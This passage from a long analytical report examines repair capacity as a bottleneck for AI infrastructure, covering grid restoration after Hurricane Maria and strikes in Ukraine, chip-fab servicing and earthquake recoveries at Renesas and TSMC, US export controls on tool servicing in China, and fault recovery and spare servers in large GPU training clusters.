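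According to Power Magazine, ENTSO-E's panel recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years, joint training for grid operators and power producers, and communications that work for at least 24 hours without the public network. The panel also recommends clear rules for reconnecting small solar installations, because uncontrolled reconnection can cause an island to collapse. These recommendations are voluntary.

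### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and left all of the island's roughly 1.5 million electricity customers without power. Most power plants survived in reasonable condition, but wind and landslides brought down much of the transmission and distribution network. The largest plants are on the south coast, while most demand is around San Juan in the north. Many of the lines that carried electricity across the mountains between them had fallen.

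The island's public utility, PREPA, was bankrupt and short of experienced line workers. American utilities usually lend each other crews after a storm, but PREPA at first hired a small contractor from Montana. It did not ask mainland utilities for help until the end of October, about six weeks after the hurricane. Thousands of outside workers eventually took part, and the US Army Corps of Engineers managed much of the reconstruction.

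Materials were also scarce, and crews sometimes had to wait for parts. The island needed tens of thousands of poles and thousands of miles of wire, nearly all of which had to come by sea. Suppliers were already busy with orders from Texas and Florida, where Hurricanes Harvey and Irma had struck a few weeks earlier.

At the end of December 2017, about 55% of customers had power. PREPA reconnected the last customers in August 2018. The late request for crews accounts for at most six of the 47 weeks. The rest came from the scale of the damage, the terrain, the shortage of materials and the time needed to build up the workforce, but the available figures do not show how much each contributed.

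On 18 April 2018, an excavator working near a transmission line caused a second blackout across the whole island. Crews had by then rebuilt most of the network, and within about a day PREPA restored power to nearly everyone who had lost it. The same utility handled both blackouts, but the first lasted hundreds of times longer for the last customers because the grid had been badly damaged.

Hurricane Maria supports the claim that repair can determine how long an outage lasts, but it also supports hardening the grid. PREPA had neglected its network for years, and crews would have had less to rebuild if the poles had been stronger and the ground around the lines clearer.

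### Ukraine from 2022 to 2026

Repair crews in Puerto Rico could expect a finished line to stay up at least until the next hurricane season, but in Ukraine a missile may hit the same substation again before crews have finished repairing it.

Russia began its first large campaign against the Ukrainian grid in October 2022. On 23 November, strikes cut power to most of the country and disconnected all the nuclear plants. Operators reconnected the three plants under Ukrainian control within about two days, but repairs took much longer. Rationing continued through the winter because the damaged network and power stations could not meet full demand. Repairs caught up after the strikes eased in early 2023, and by April Ukraine was exporting electricity again.

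In the spring of 2024, Russia concentrated its attacks on Ukrainian power stations and disabled about 9,000 megawatts of capacity. This damage was harder to repair between attacks because rebuilding a turbine hall takes much longer than reconnecting a substation.

Other countries have sent Ukraine transformers, generators and parts of retired power stations, but compatibility limits their use. Ukraine's main high-voltage lines run at 330 and 750 kilovolts, while most of the European Union uses 400, so many spare transformers there don't fit. Lithuania could send some of its own because its grid also uses 330 kilovolts. When no compatible spare is available, Ukraine has to order a new transformer and faces the same factory lead times as other buyers.

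The attacks intensified again in the autumn of 2026. On 3 November, Russia hit a substation critical to a nuclear plant during the year's biggest attack on Ukrainian energy, according to *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (Culverwell, 2026). Eight days later, it hit six major substations, according to *Russia strikes 6 major power substations, causing outages across Ukraine* (Shakhova, 2026).

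*Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that strikes damaged ten facilities of the energy company DTEK in the Kyiv region in one week, and that repairs were taking four days. If every facility took four days to repair and strikes continued at that rate, Little's law implies that about six would be out of service at any time (10 × 4/7 = 5.7). Doubling the speed of repair would reduce that to about three.

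Little's law leaves out the effect of a second strike on an unfinished repair, which was a problem by mid-November, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*. Suppose strikes on one substation come at random, every T days on average, and each one sends the crew back to the beginning. If the repair would take R days without interruption, then

average outage = T × (e^(R/T) − 1)

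If strikes come every ten days on average and each destroys all the repair work done so far, a four-day repair leads to an average outage of 4.9 days, and a 20-day repair leads to one of 64 days. Making the repair five times as long makes the outage 13 times as long, because the crew rarely gets 20 days in a row without a strike. Real strikes don't always destroy all the work, and an attacker who watches for repairs could do more damage than one who strikes at random. Still, the calculation shows why spare parts near the site are worth more under repeated attack than in peacetime.

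An attacker can prolong repairs by hitting equipment that is slow to replace. *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukraine has protected its big autotransformers (a type of transformer common on high-voltage grids) fairly well. Russia now targets the switches, relays and other smaller equipment around them, and replacements take a long time to arrive. The account comes from Ukrenergo, Ukraine's grid operator, which can see where the missiles land but has to infer why Russia chose those targets. If its reading is correct, protecting transformers has moved the repair bottleneck to cheaper parts, which Ukraine could stock in larger numbers.

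The protection may also be less complete than Katola suggests. Mukhina reports that only a third of the country's transformers have shields against strikes. Both could be right if the shielded third includes most of the largest units.

Repair workers are also in danger. Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, says Russia targets repair crews (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). An attack that injures a crew reduces the capacity to repair the sites it would have gone to next. Even the threat of an attack delays work, since crews have to take shelter during air-raid alerts. As with cables in a sea closed to ships, extra workers help only once they can reach the site safely.

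Of these cases, Ukraine provides the strongest evidence that repair capacity can limit a power supply, because new damage keeps occurring while crews work. It also supports the rival explanations, since air defence and shielding reduce the number of repairs needed, and extra generating plants or links to neighbouring countries supply customers while repairs continue.

### What large data centres change

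A large data centre can disturb a grid by disconnecting suddenly. Its electronics are sensitive to voltage, so when a fault elsewhere causes a brief dip, the site may switch to its own batteries and generators to protect its computers. If many sites do this at once, the grid loses a large amount of demand in moments and its frequency jumps.

This happened in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. After a fault on a 230-kilovolt line, numerous data centres switched to backup power and demand fell by roughly 3,000 megawatts, according to *Large Load Risk* from Texas RE, the organisation that oversees grid reliability in Texas. Existing controls restored normal conditions, though more slowly than usual. The Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of eastern North America, is large enough to absorb such a loss. But 3,000 megawatts is about half of the demand Portugal lost in April 2025,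 and a restoration island serving that much demand would probably collapse if half of it disconnected.

Reconnecting the load can be just as dangerous. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, includes a simulation in which data centres disconnect and then quickly reconnect. This causes several generators to fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

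Data centres can also weaken the last defence against a blackout. When frequency falls too far, automatic equipment disconnects some customers so that the rest keep their supply. American load-shedding programmes are designed for a shortfall of up to 25% of demand. Suppose a region has 10,000 megawatts of demand and can shed 2,500. If it adds 2,000 megawatts of data centres that don't take part in the programme, the share it can shed falls from 25% to 21%. NERC points out that developers can build a large site in 12 to 18 months, while the rules require a review of these programmes only every five years.

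Most data centres will have to wait for power during a restoration. NERC says large loads are unlikely to be reconnected in the early stages of a black start unless the grid depends on them, as it may depend on the compressor stations that supply gas to power plants. An AI training site would rarely meet that condition. Under the 5% rule of thumb, connecting a 1,000-megawatt site in one step would require about 20,000 megawatts of running generators. Spain had restored only 12,800 megawatts of demand after ten and a half hours.

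A site that can come back in small steps would be easier to accommodate. NERC describes a large load that returns in stages, and says it needs a communication channel to coordinate with the grid operator. NERC also recommends limits on how quickly and how far such a load may vary while it is part of an island. Training runs can have trouble staying within these limits, because thousands of accelerators may switch between heavy calculation and waiting for data at the same moment, making the site's demand rise and fall. Software that smooths the accelerators' power use, or batteries in the server racks, can reduce these swings.

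A data centre that met those conditions might be useful early on. Generators in a new island need steady demand, and a site that could hold its consumption at 20 megawatts would be more predictable than a suburb. This is an inference from how islands work. The site would also have to stay connected through the larger voltage and frequency swings of a small grid, and many current data centres would switch back to their own power during those swings.

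The simplest way for a data centre to help the grid is to stay off it by running on batteries and generators, as three sites near North Hyde did. This leaves more of a limited supply for other customers. A site can stay off the grid only while its fuel lasts and its generators keep working, and in a regional blackout other users may need the same fuel deliveries.

Sending power from a data centre to the grid is much more difficult. The batteries in a typical data centre carry its load for a few minutes until the generators start. Many of the generators can supply only the building, since they lack the controls, protection equipment and permission to run in sync with the grid. A site with its own gas plant or a very large battery could in principle support an isolated section of the grid or start another power station. Its owner would need an agreement with the grid operator and regular tests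 beforehand. In Spain, even some power plants that were required to start without grid power failed when operators needed them.

The American guideline on large loads, which NERC's stakeholder group published in early May 2026, is voluntary, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*. MRO's *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations* describes it as an interim measure while NERC updates its formal standards. Until those updates are finished, whether a restoration plan accounts for a new data centre depends largely on the utility and the site's owner.

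## Servicing and repairing chip-making machines

A data centre with a secure power supply still needs new accelerators, and the factories that make them rely on outside engineers every day. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers by repeating a few basic steps hundreds of times. Deposition machines add a layer of material, lithography machines print a pattern on it with light, and etching machines cut the pattern into the layer. Other machines measure the result and look for defects.

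Five companies dominate the supply of these machines: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Their engineers also do much of the installation, maintenance and repair at customers' sites, which is known as field service. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

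### Why the machines need constant service

Chip-making machines use up parts even when nothing goes wrong. The plasma in an etching machine erodes the rings around the wafer, and the lasers in lithography machines wear out. A deposition machine coats its own walls with material that eventually flakes off. Engineers stop each machine on a schedule to clean it and replace the worn parts.

Calibration can take longer than the repair. A lithography machine has to align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres, and a new part or a small earthquake can disturb that alignment. Before production resumes, engineers adjust the machine, print test wafers and measure them.

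When a machine stops unexpectedly, the engineers on site compare its sensor readings with known faults. If they can't find the cause, they call in a second line of specialists, and after that the people who designed the machine. The *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report profiles a second-line engineer in Arizona who supports extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Fewer people are available at each successive level, so a fab with plenty of engineers who can change a worn part can still wait for one of the few who understand a rare fault.

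### ASML's engineers and spare parts

ASML, the only manufacturer of EUV machines, has around 10,000 customer support employees for thousands of machines worldwide. That is a little under a quarter of its workforce, which passed 44,000 in 2025. The support staff include specialists who help customers get better results from working machines, so fewer than 10,000 people do repairs. Maintenance and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, or about 25% of ASML's sales.

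Customers pay for this service because a stopped machine costs them thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML. At €2,000 a minute, one day would cost €2.9 million. ASML's NXE:3800E, an EUV machine, can print 230 wafers an hour, or 5,520 a day. If a chip design needs 20 passes through such machines, the fab loses about 276 finished wafers for each day one machine is idle.

ASML stores spare parts close to its customers and says it meets more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours. But a repair can need several parts. If each has a 99% chance of arriving within a day, independently of the others, a repair that needs ten parts has about a 90% chance of getting them all in that time.

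Many of the spares are repaired parts. In 2025, ASML reused 90% of the parts that came back from customers and its own factories. By Little's law, if customers replace ten units of a part each week, and shipping and repairing each one takes eight weeks, about 80 are out of use at any time. Cutting the eight weeks to four would free 40 without making new ones. This is one advantage of repair centres near customers, such as the one ASML planned in 2025 for Beijing.

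Repair knowledge can also disappear while a machine still works. About 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The company's PAS 5500 dates from the early 1990s, and since then some of the machine's electronics have become obsolete, suppliers have ended support, and engineers who know it have retired. ASML is redesigning parts and reverse-engineering old ones to support the model until at least 2035.

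### Recoveries at Renesas and TSMC

Four events at two companies give some idea of how quickly a fab recovers from sudden damage, which routine service can't show. Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars and other products, lost production at its Naka factory after an earthquake in 2011 and a fire in 2021. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had to stop machines after earthquakes in 2024 and 2025.

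| | Naka, March 2011 | Naka, March 2021 | TSMC, April 2024 | TSMC, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines damaged | Hundreds | 23 | No figure | No firm figure |
| Outside helpers at peak | Over 2,500 a day | About 1,600 a day | No figure | No figure |
| Restart | 43 days for tests, 82 for mass production | 29 days | Over 80% of facilities within about a day | Most production within 2 days |
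| Full output | About 142 days (forecast) | 97 days | No figure | No figure for the slowest fab |
| Wafers lost | No figure | About a quarter of those in process | No figure | Estimates from under 20,000 to 30,000 |

The 2011 earthquake stopped eight Renesas factories. Two weeks later, only the Naka factory was still shut because of damage, according to Renesas. Walls and ceilings had collapsed in its clean rooms, where filters normally keep the air almost free of dust. Renesas expected to need six months to restart mass production.

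The Renesas fab's recovery took less than three months. Carmakers, electronics companies, toolmakers and builders sent people who worked around the clock. In *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*, Matsuo (2015) credits them with halving the recovery time. Matsuo interviewed Renesas managers and had advised one of the companies that became Renesas. The original estimate was made only ten days after the earthquake, so part of the improvement may reflect its pessimism. Still, this is some of the best evidence that extra people can shorten a fab's recovery.

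After the 2011 earthquake, Renesas began test production at its factory on 23 April and mass production in the first week of June. In *Aim to Return to Pre-Earthquake Level of Supply Capacity in October* (2011), Renesas forecast that the factory would start as many wafers as before the earthquake by the end of July. Even then, customers had to wait about two months for the wafers to pass through the factory.

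Matsuo cites a suggestion that customers' certification requirements prolonged the outage at Renesas. Buyers of car chips certify the production line, so Renesas could not easily change its machines or methods. More repair workers cannot remove the wait for certification, just as they cannot remove the wait for a cable ship's permit.

The 2021 fire burned only about 5% of the first-floor clean room and 11 machines, about 2% of those in the building, according to SemiMedia (2021). But soot spread much further, and production stopped throughout the building. Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) added 12 more affected machines. Helpers cleaned the walls and floors and replaced the air filters, and the clean room was running again after 21 days, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021).

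Production restarted eight days later at just under 10% of capacity. The recovery then depended more on replacing machines than on cleaning. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) reported that 17 of the 23 replacements would arrive in April, and that the factory could reach full output without four of the others. The last one it needed, a polishing machine, arrived on 27 May, 69 days after the fire, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021). Installing and starting up the remaining equipment took another four weeks, and the factory reached full output on 24 June, more than three weeks later than Renesas had planned in April.

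If output rose steadily between the reported dates, the resilience curve implies that Naka lost the equivalent of roughly 53 days of full production, 29 before the restart and 24 while output recovered. More cleaners could have reduced the loss before the restart, but reducing the loss after it would have required faster deliveries, faster installation or spare machines.

After 2011, Renesas planned to strengthen its buildings and equipment and set a target of restarting within a month of a similar earthquake. No comparable earthquake has tested that target. When a weaker one hit in March 2022, Renesas restarted some production at its Naka factory the next day and expected full capacity within a week, according to Evertiq's *Renesas looks to return to normal following earthquake*. The factory may have been stronger by then, but it also shook much less.

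TSMC's stoppages were far shorter. After the earthquake of 3 April 2024, the company restored over 80% of its facilities by the following night, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC "Over 80% of Facilities Restored... Construction of New Plant Resumes"*. After the earthquake of 21 January 2025, it largely resumed normal production within two days, although the recovery date for one older fab remained uncertain, according to reports collected by the research company TrendForce (2025). TSMC (2025) found no structural damage, so engineers mostly had to check and recalibrate machines.

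TSMC lost about NT$3 billion (roughly US$90 million) after insurance in the 2024 earthquake and NT$5.3 billion (US$160 million) in the weaker 2025 earthquake. The 2025 shaking was strongest at the science park in southern Taiwan, where TSMC has some of its most advanced production, while the 2024 earthquake struck off the east coast.

*Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the number of wafers affected by the 2025 earthquake at up to 20,000, while TrendForce estimates between 25,000 and 30,000. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 12.9 million 12-inch wafers in 2024, or about 35,000 a day, so even the highest estimate is less than one day's shipments.

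Neither earthquake stopped production for long or caused a long shortage, even though TSMC makes an enormous share of advanced chips. This is some evidence against the rival explanation that AI infrastructure is vulnerable mainly because a few companies make its chips. Concentration probably does the most harm when repairs are also slow.

### If several leading fabs failed at once

Nobody has had to repair several badly damaged leading fabs at the same time. The 2011 earthquake was only a partial test. Seven of the eight Renesas factories needed much less help than Naka, so toolmakers and customers could concentrate on one site. Naka also made about 20% of the world's microcontrollers (small control chips) for cars, which gave several customers the same reason to send people.

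Many of the 2,500 people at Naka were builders or employees of other manufacturers, so peak numbers of helpers do not measure how many toolmaker engineers a fab needs. Companies could probably find more builders, but engineers who can realign a particular lithography machine are much scarcer.

If five fabs each asked for 500 ASML employees, they would be asking for a quarter of ASML's support staff, and many of the rest would have the wrong skills. Sending those engineers would also leave machines elsewhere with less support. Chipmakers could lend maintenance staff from undamaged fabs, but those people might not know how to fix the rarest faults.

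If the machines only need realigning, the delay depends on the number of specialist teams. Suppose an earthquake disturbs 120 lithography machines and each takes a team three days to realign. Forty teams would finish in nine days, and ten teams would take 36. Damage to the roads or the local parts depot could slow every team. Storing parts next to a fab speeds up ordinary repairs, but the same event can damage both the fab and the parts.

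Replacing destroyed machines would take much longer. At the end of 2025, ASML had orders worth €38.8 billion, about 19 months of machine sales at that year's rate. A damaged fab could get machines sooner if other customers gave up their places in the queue. Renesas got most of its replacement machines within six weeks in 2021, but it needed only about 20, and none was an EUV machine. Toolmakers could probably realign misaligned machines across a region within weeks, but they are unlikely to replace the lithography machines of several leading fabs within months.

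### Servicing in China since October 2022

In China, the machines are undamaged but some of the manufacturers' engineers have left. In October 2022, the United States began requiring American companies, citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, including by servicing machines. The rule covered fabs that made advanced memory chips or processors of about 16 nanometres or below.

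Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA soon withdrew staff from YMTC, China's largest manufacturer of flash memory. ASML told its American employees not to support any customers in China while it worked out which fabs the rule covered.

The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. It also requires export licences for immersion lithography machines, the next most advanced type, and since January 2025 has required them for more kinds of measuring and inspection equipment. But according to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines already in Chinese fabs, including models the companies can no longer sell there.

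Some forecasts of the restrictions' effects were too pessimistic about China's chipmakers. In December 2022, TrendForce said the restrictions could force YMTC out of the market for its main type of flash memory by 2024, but YMTC was still selling new generations of it in 2025. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC also makes Huawei's AI accelerators.

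SMIC's total capacity grew from the equivalent of about 714,000 eight-inch wafers a month at the end of 2022 to about 948,000 at the end of 2024. Much of this growth was in older types of chip that the service rule does not cover, so the figures are weak evidence about advanced production. None of this evidence shows how often the machines broke down, or how many additional advanced chips the fabs would have made with full support.

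In 2018, the United States restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company preparing to make memory chips. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. Jinhua also lost its Taiwanese technology partner, and the timing probably mattered too, because a new fab needs toolmakers to install its machines and make them work together. By contrast, YMTC and SMIC had working production lines by 2022, and engineers with years of experience on them.

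Chinese fabs had several ways to replace the missing service. Toolmakers hire most of their field engineers in China locally, and fabs or repair companies can hire these engineers after a toolmaker leaves. ChinaTalk reports that subcontractors are common and that unauthorised suppliers sell copied parts throughout the industry. Chinese etching and deposition machines are close to the level that advanced chips require, although they may process fewer wafers an hour.

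Lithography is harder to replace, and China still has ASML's help with it. The years since 2022 therefore show that advanced fabs can keep running without much of their American service, but not what would happen if ASML and Tokyo Electron left as well.

Some experts mentioned in ChinaTalk's article expect all these machines to stop within a year without foreign service. Random breakdowns alone are unlikely to cause that. If each machine had a 5% chance each month of a fault that local engineers couldn't fix, 54% would still work after a year, and more if engineers reused parts from the broken ones. The monthly chance would have to be 22% for only 5% of the machines to still work after a year.

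A shortage of a part that every machine uses up could stop them much sooner. If every light source needs a new module at least every six months and nobody in China can make one, all the machines will stop within six months of the stockpile running out. China's ability to make lithography lasers is therefore a better test of how long the machines can keep running than its number of engineers. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton supply these lasers, and ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese replacement. If RSLaser's lasers work well enough in ASML's machines, they could keep them running for much longer.

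### The MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict service by non-American companies too. Its sponsors argue that American controls on chip-making equipment are stricter than those of US allies and put American companies at a disadvantage, according to Senator Andy Kim's office.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which was before a House committee in April 2026, would first have American officials negotiate with countries that make important chip-making equipment. If those countries did not adopt matching controls within 240 days, the United States would require a licence for all servicing of covered equipment at listed fabs. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. Versions of the bill introduced earlier that month allowed only 150 days.

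The bill covers foreign machines that contain any controlled American content or rely on American technology. It requires officials to apply the same presumption of denial to service licences as to exports to the listed fabs. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the original bill also covers spare parts and technical support, and automatically includes the subsidiaries of named Chinese companies. Under existing rules, officials assess each subsidiary separately.

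Restrictions on parts may prove more effective than restrictions on people. If a Dutch company leaves China, its former employees there can stay and work for someone else, but a laser has to come from a factory that can make it. ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers if ASML had to stop servicing the machines. It also expects the administration to enforce the bill no more than it has to.

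In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The Dutch government formally rejected the proposal in November, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026). A Dutch minister said it would put Europe at a disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

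As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill. Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If Congress passed the April text at the end of December, the 240 days would run until late August 2027. China's fabs would have at least that long to stockpile parts, unless allied governments acted sooner.

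The bill could also affect the toolmakers' ability to help customers elsewhere. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. If ASML lost much of that business, it might cut its support staff in China, or move some of them to other countries, where they would add to its reserve of engineers. ChinaTalk says servicing machines in China brings in as much as 25% of a company's income, but this seems too high for ASML, since maintenance and upgrades worldwide made up only about 25% of its sales in 2025.

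### From lost chips to lost compute

When a fab stops, finished chips keep arriving for a while because some are already in warehouses and others are in packaging, where they are put into protective cases and connected to memory and circuit boards. Suppose an accelerator spends four months in the fab and another two in packaging, server assembly and installation. If the whole fab stops, deliveries can continue for about two months. If a fire destroys only the machines for the first steps and the rest can keep running, deliveries can continue for almost six months.

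Shipments can also lag behind production during a recovery. After the 2021 fire, Renesas' Naka factory returned to full output on day 97, but Renesas expected shipments to recover about four weeks after that (*UPDATE 10*, 2021). Renesas had little finished stock to ship in the meantime. The affected stock was worth about 2 billion yen, less than five days of the building's normal output of 13 billion yen a month.

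Customers' stocks and alternative suppliers can keep production going through a longer stoppage. In June 2011, Toyota's production in Japan was only 16% below the previous year's, although Renesas did not expect to ship newly made chips from Naka until August. Toyota had also been short of hundreds of other parts, so its recovery does not reflect the chip supply alone. Renesas later urged customers to keep 3.5 to 4.5 months of chips in stock.

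AI companies are in one respect better protected than carmakers from a loss of chip supply, because they can keep using the accelerators they already have, while a carmaker needs new chips for every car. Losing new supply mainly slows an AI company's growth at first, since only a small share of its accelerators fail or are retired each month.

Suppose the world has 10 million accelerators, receives 400,000 new ones a month and retires 50,000. If deliveries stop for two months, the total falls by only 1%, to 9.9 million. Without the stoppage it would have reached 10.7 million, so AI companies have 7.5% less compute than they planned. They could still serve most existing users, but a training run that depended on the new accelerators would have to wait or run on fewer.

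The shortfall of 800,000 accelerators remains after the fab recovers. If the fab was running at full capacity before the damage, returning to its old output only stops the shortfall from growing. To eliminate the shortfall, the manufacturer has to produce more than it did before, which may mean buying extra machines from the same toolmakers that supplied the replacements.

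## Repairing data centres and AI servers

Accelerators fail regularly in use. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused most of them. One fault can stop thousands of accelerators because most large training runs are synchronous, meaning the accelerators exchange results at each step and none can continue until all have finished. A chatbot service is easier to keep running because its operator can send questions to other servers if one fails.

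Operators usually recover from these faults within minutes or hours, but damage to the building can take months to repair. After the strikes in the Gulf, Amazon could not recover some of its customers' data.

### From a fault to a restart

To resume a stopped run, the operator has to find the faulty part, reset or replace it, and reload a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model and everything else the run needs to continue.

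Finding the faulty server is difficult because one bad server leaves all the others idle too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes Meta's method. Every 5 to 20 seconds, a program collects data from all the GPUs and works out which ones are waiting for which others. It then follows that chain to the server holding up the rest. When the researchers deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, the program identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

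A defective chip can also produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. During a Meta run with about 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days.

Other parts slow down without failing, and *MCCL* (2026) notes that they can hold back a run for thousands of steps. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, cites two studies of slow runs. One found that slow parts affected 59% of large jobs and delayed them by about 35% on average. The other found that 42.5% of jobs had stragglers, mainly because the software divided the work unevenly, which technicians can't fix.

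A failure wipes out all the work done since the last checkpoint, but saving checkpoints too often also wastes time. John Young published a rule for balancing the two costs in 1974:

best interval = √(2 × δ × M)

where δ is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. Saving took 18 to 32 seconds on the Korean cluster. With 30-second saves and a failure every three hours, the best interval is about 13 minutes. Saving then takes up about 4% of the time, and redoing lost work takes another 4%.

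If a server is at fault, software can replace it in the run with a spare and open a repair ticket. A technician later swaps the broken part and tests the server, and the part goes back to its manufacturer. But many faults need no technician. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and cites another study of 256 GPUs in which the share was 73%. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, and the prescribed remedy for eight of them was to restart the program or reset the GPU.

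According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair, so BlueLM's engineers leave them out of large runs. On the Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training. Most of these exclusions were deliberate, because operators suspected the servers were slow.

The median stoppage on that cluster was 1.9 hours when software restarted the run and 3.3 hours when people did. The comparison rests on only four automatic recoveries and 17 manual ones, and the software may have handled easier faults. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours. Lablup attributes the long ones to failures at night or on weekends, when staff were slow to respond.

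Missing GPU licences delayed some of the automatic restarts for hours. Nobody had renewed the licences after a hardware replacement, so the repaired servers could not rejoin the cluster and the run could not get the 60 servers it needed. Lablup solved the problem with licences that can move between machines.

### Recovery at 100,000 GPUs

Meta's newer, 32,000-GPU run had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78% of them, and memory faults were the most common cause. The run still spent 95 to 97% of its time training. The Llama 3 figures work out at about 3.8 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers if each server held eight GPUs, so the rate seems to have fallen by about 40%.

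Failures disrupt larger clusters more because more parts can fail and restarting takes longer. *MCCL* estimates that even if each network link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 44% of the time for training.

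Very little of those 10 minutes is spent on repair. Finding replacement GPUs can take up to five minutes, though keeping some on standby makes it much faster. Re-establishing the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

To stop fewer GPUs when one fails, Meta's engineers divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. Only the group with the failed GPU stops, while the others keep training. The stopped group then copies the current model from neighbouring groups and rejoins. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to about 80%. In a test on 256 GPUs, the method did not noticeably harm the final model.

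How much this helps depends on the failure rate, which is less certain than it looks. At the rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 50 minutes rather than every 18 minutes. The table shows the share of time left for training at each rate, calculated by subtracting the stall from the time between failures.

| Time between failures | 10-minute stall | 3-minute stall |
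|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 83% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 94% |

Redundancy and better software reduce the time a training run loses to broken GPUs. If spares are ready, repairing the GPUs twice as fast would not shorten the stall.

Redundancy also helps with network faults. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a cluster of 24,000 GPUs in which link failures increasingly needed manual repair. Connecting some network cards through two separate sets of switches reduced idle GPU time by about 30%.

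### Why repair time sets the number of spares

Repair time determines how many spares the operator has to buy. Suppose a run needs 1,000 servers, and one server a day develops a fault that needs repair. That is about 3% a month, and IBM reported 2 to 5% for its hardware, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Palm's theorem, used earlier for transformers, gives the number of spares that would keep the run at full size 99% of the time.

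| Average repair time | Servers in repair on average | Spares needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 days | 5 | 11 |
| 14 days | 14 | 23 |
| 30 days | 30 | 43 |

Cutting the repair time from 30 days to five would free 32 servers. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives a price of about $190,000 for an H100 server, so the 32 servers cost about $6 million.

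*SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, reports that Microsoft made a similar improvement in 2025 on a cluster of 2,144 accelerators of a new, unnamed type. The average time to replace a faulty server with a working one fell from 116 hours to 12, close to the 5-day and 12-hour rows of the table. Much of the gain came from faster detection and testing. Between March and August, the average time to detect a disruption fell from 27 hours to under one, and the time to test the replacement fell from 29 hours to about four and a half. Software also began to send fault reports straight to the team that runs the physical machines, so the team could move the work to a healthy server before anyone repaired the broken one.

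Physical repair was harder to speed up. It often took several days, mainly because of outside companies' servicing schedules, according to Microsoft Research. IBM also needed the manufacturer for many of its repairs. These cases are the best evidence that repair capacity is scarce in the routine running of AI servers. The scarcity may be less of a problem for established accelerators, which more engineers know how to fix.

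In the meantime, spares let training jobs resume quickly after a fault. By July 2025, the average job on Microsoft's cluster was running again within 10 minutes, compared with two and a half hours in March. Users held about 3.4% of the cluster's capacity in reserve, equivalent to around 72 accelerators.

As with transformers, the operator needs more spares if faults come in groups, which a design flaw can cause. At Meta, a single firmware bug stopped drives from accepting new data and caused a growing number of storage failures. Spares also have to be available when they are needed. On the Korean cluster, small jobs sometimes occupied the three spare servers, which could delay the restart of a run that needed 60 servers.

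### Rack-scale systems and liquid cooling

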